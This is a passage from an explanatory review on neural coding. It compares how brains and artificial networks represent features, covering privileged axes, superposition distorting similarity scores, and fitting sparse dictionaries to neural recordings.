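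The reason the axes agree is less clear. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, networks pushed towards those axes classified images more accurately than networks pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers take this as support for the view that certain axes help networks with nonlinear activation functions. However, their measure of alignment depends on the geometry of the whole population as well as on single units, so pushing a network away from the reference may have damaged what it represented as well as changing its axes. Robinson (2025) reports that whether units specialise as they do in brains depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture,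 so the activation function is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a proof that the single units of two networks must match if the networks solve a sufficiently hard task, are sufficiently minimal, and have representations in adjacent layers that match up to a linear transformation. Minimality seems the hardest condition to meet. The network with the sentiment unit was far from minimal, since it could lose that unit with little effect because other units carried the same information. Brains have many similarly tuned neurons, so they probably aren't minimal either.

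### Noise, damage and new learning

Several older arguments about codes start from problems that living brains face, such as unreliable neurons or the need to keep learning. These arguments are much weaker for a network that runs on reliable hardware and no longer learns.

| Argument | What it assumes | A trained network in use |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each thing over many units, or keep duplicates, in case some die | units fail | no unit fails |
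| Choose a code that unreliable neurons can't garble | each unit is noisy | rounding errors are tiny |
| Give each memory its own connections, so that new ones don't overwrite it | learning happens one thing after another | the weights are fixed |

Some arguments on both sides are weaker for artificial networks than for brains. Resistance to damage was an argument for distributed codes, and localists proposed redundant grandmother cells for the same reason. Catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old, was one of Page's main reasons for keeping localist units. But language models usually learn from shuffled text, which interleaves old and new facts much as the hippocampus does for the cortex in complementary learning systems theory. A language model therefore has less need than a brain to protect each fact with separate connections.

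All three conditions can arise again during training. Dropout temporarily damages the network, and in Gale and colleagues' networks heavy dropout led to more selective units. Further training on a narrow topic can overwrite earlier learning because the old examples are no longer mixed in. When features overlap, each one interferes with the readout of the others, much as noise would, even though the arithmetic is exact.

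Duplicated units are common in trained networks, so they must have a cause other than the risk of damage. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training does little to remove a duplicate once it forms.

### Recording and intervening

The experiments on concept cells recorded neurons without changing them. Physiologists can also stimulate a brain, but the current from an electrode usually affects many neurons around it, and techniques that use light to stimulate chosen cells are mostly limited to animals. With either method, the experimenter can't rerun the same moment without the stimulation, because the brain's state has changed.

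In an artificial network, you can set any unit to any value, run the same input with and without the change, and repeat this for a million inputs. You can also read every weight. Plaut and McClelland object that recordings show activity, while the knowledge lies in the connections. Their objection still limits what physiologists can conclude from a concept cell, but researchers studying an artificial unit can respond to it with another experiment. Tuning curves were often the best evidence available for brains, but there is little excuse for relying on them alone when studying an artificial network.

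Intervening on a unit has limits. Duplicate units can hide what it does, and setting its activation to an extreme value can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Both problems would apply equally to switching single human neurons on and off.

### When the same features look different

Ideas also travel from artificial networks to brains. Neuroscientists often compare two systems, such as a monkey's visual cortex and an image classifier, by asking whether they find the same pairs of inputs similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* gives a proof that feature superposition can make this comparison misleading. For many uncorrelated features of equal variance, the score approaches

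$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$ in one system, and $B_{ij}$ is their overlap in the other. The score depends on how the systems arrange their features as well as on which features they have.

The similarity score can be higher for two networks that have fewer features in common. Suppose two networks each store the same four features on two units. In one, the first unit goes up for feature 1 and down for feature 2, and the second unit does the same for features 3 and 4. The other pairs feature 1 with 3 and feature 2 with 4. Each network's table of overlaps has four entries of 1, for each feature with itself, and four of −1, for the features that share a unit. The squares sum to 8 in each table, but only the four 1s are in the same places, so the score is 4/8,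 or 0.5. Now suppose two networks each store four features, with a separate unit for each, but have only three features in common. Their score is 3/4, or 0.75.

The effect grows with compression. If two systems each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions along independent random directions, the expected score is only about 0.09. In simulations, sparse autoencoders trained on the activity alone recovered enough of the features to restore much of the agreement. The researchers then used two kinds of real image model, CLIP and DINO, to predict one model's activity from the other's. For most pairs of models and layers, the autoencoders' features gave better predictions than the raw activity did. This result is less convincing than the simulations, because the autoencoders were trained partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's.

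For brains, the argument means that a low similarity score needn't imply different features. But the low scores in the simulations come from independent random directions, and Khosla and colleagues found that brains and networks share axes to some extent, which makes the distortion smaller the more axes they share. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests a compromise between matching single units and allowing any linear mixture, which is to mix axes only within limited subspaces.

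### Fitting dictionaries to brains

If brains use feature superposition, sparse dictionaries should help us interpret their activity too. In 2023, David Klindt and colleagues had some success finding interpretable directions in brain recordings, though this alone doesn't show that brains use feature superposition.

The amount of data is a large obstacle to learning dictionaries from brain recordings. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activity patterns and recorded every unit in the layer, whereas a good recording from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex might include 110 neurons and 3,200 images. If 20 of 10,000 features are active at once, then by the rule from compressed sensing, recovering them takes on the order of $20 \ln(10{,}000/20)$, or about 124 neurons. The cortex has far more neurons than that, but the recording has too few, so a dictionary fitted to it could easily miss features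 that the brain can read without difficulty.

It would also help to know when a dictionary has only one right answer. *Complete or Sparse*, from October 2026, addresses this for networks trained to classify inputs, where a few underlying variables determine each input. It identifies three cases:

- Each unit represents exactly one variable if there are as many units as variables, neither can be negative, and the network uses as little activity as possible. (There are no spare units here for pairs like those in Whittington and colleagues' counterexample.) The paper offers this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells.
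- If the labels depend only on a smaller number of weighted sums of the variables, the units represent mixtures. A sparse method can still recover every variable, provided that few are active at once and no two such combinations give the same sums.
- If there are fewer units than the labels require, the best code is generally nonlinear, and the guarantees no longer hold.

The first case gives a localist code for variables. It would be a code for grandmothers only if "grandmother" were one of the variables, and the theorem doesn't specify what they are. In the second case, the variables can be recovered in principle, but ordinary dictionary learning may not recover them. In simulations where only one variable was active at a time, the learned elements had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables, and the match was worse when more variables were active at once.

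If different systems recover the same variables, units that are easy to interpret in one system should have close counterparts in others. *Complete or Sparse* reports this pattern in all twelve comparisons among four image models, and a weaker one among three language models. In recordings of 58 neurons from one macaque and 110 from another, the correlation between how interpretable a neuron was and how well it matched a neuron in the other animal was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. With so few neurons recorded, a neuron's counterpart would usually be missing from the other animal's recording, so this test was unlikely to find a strong relationship even if one exists.
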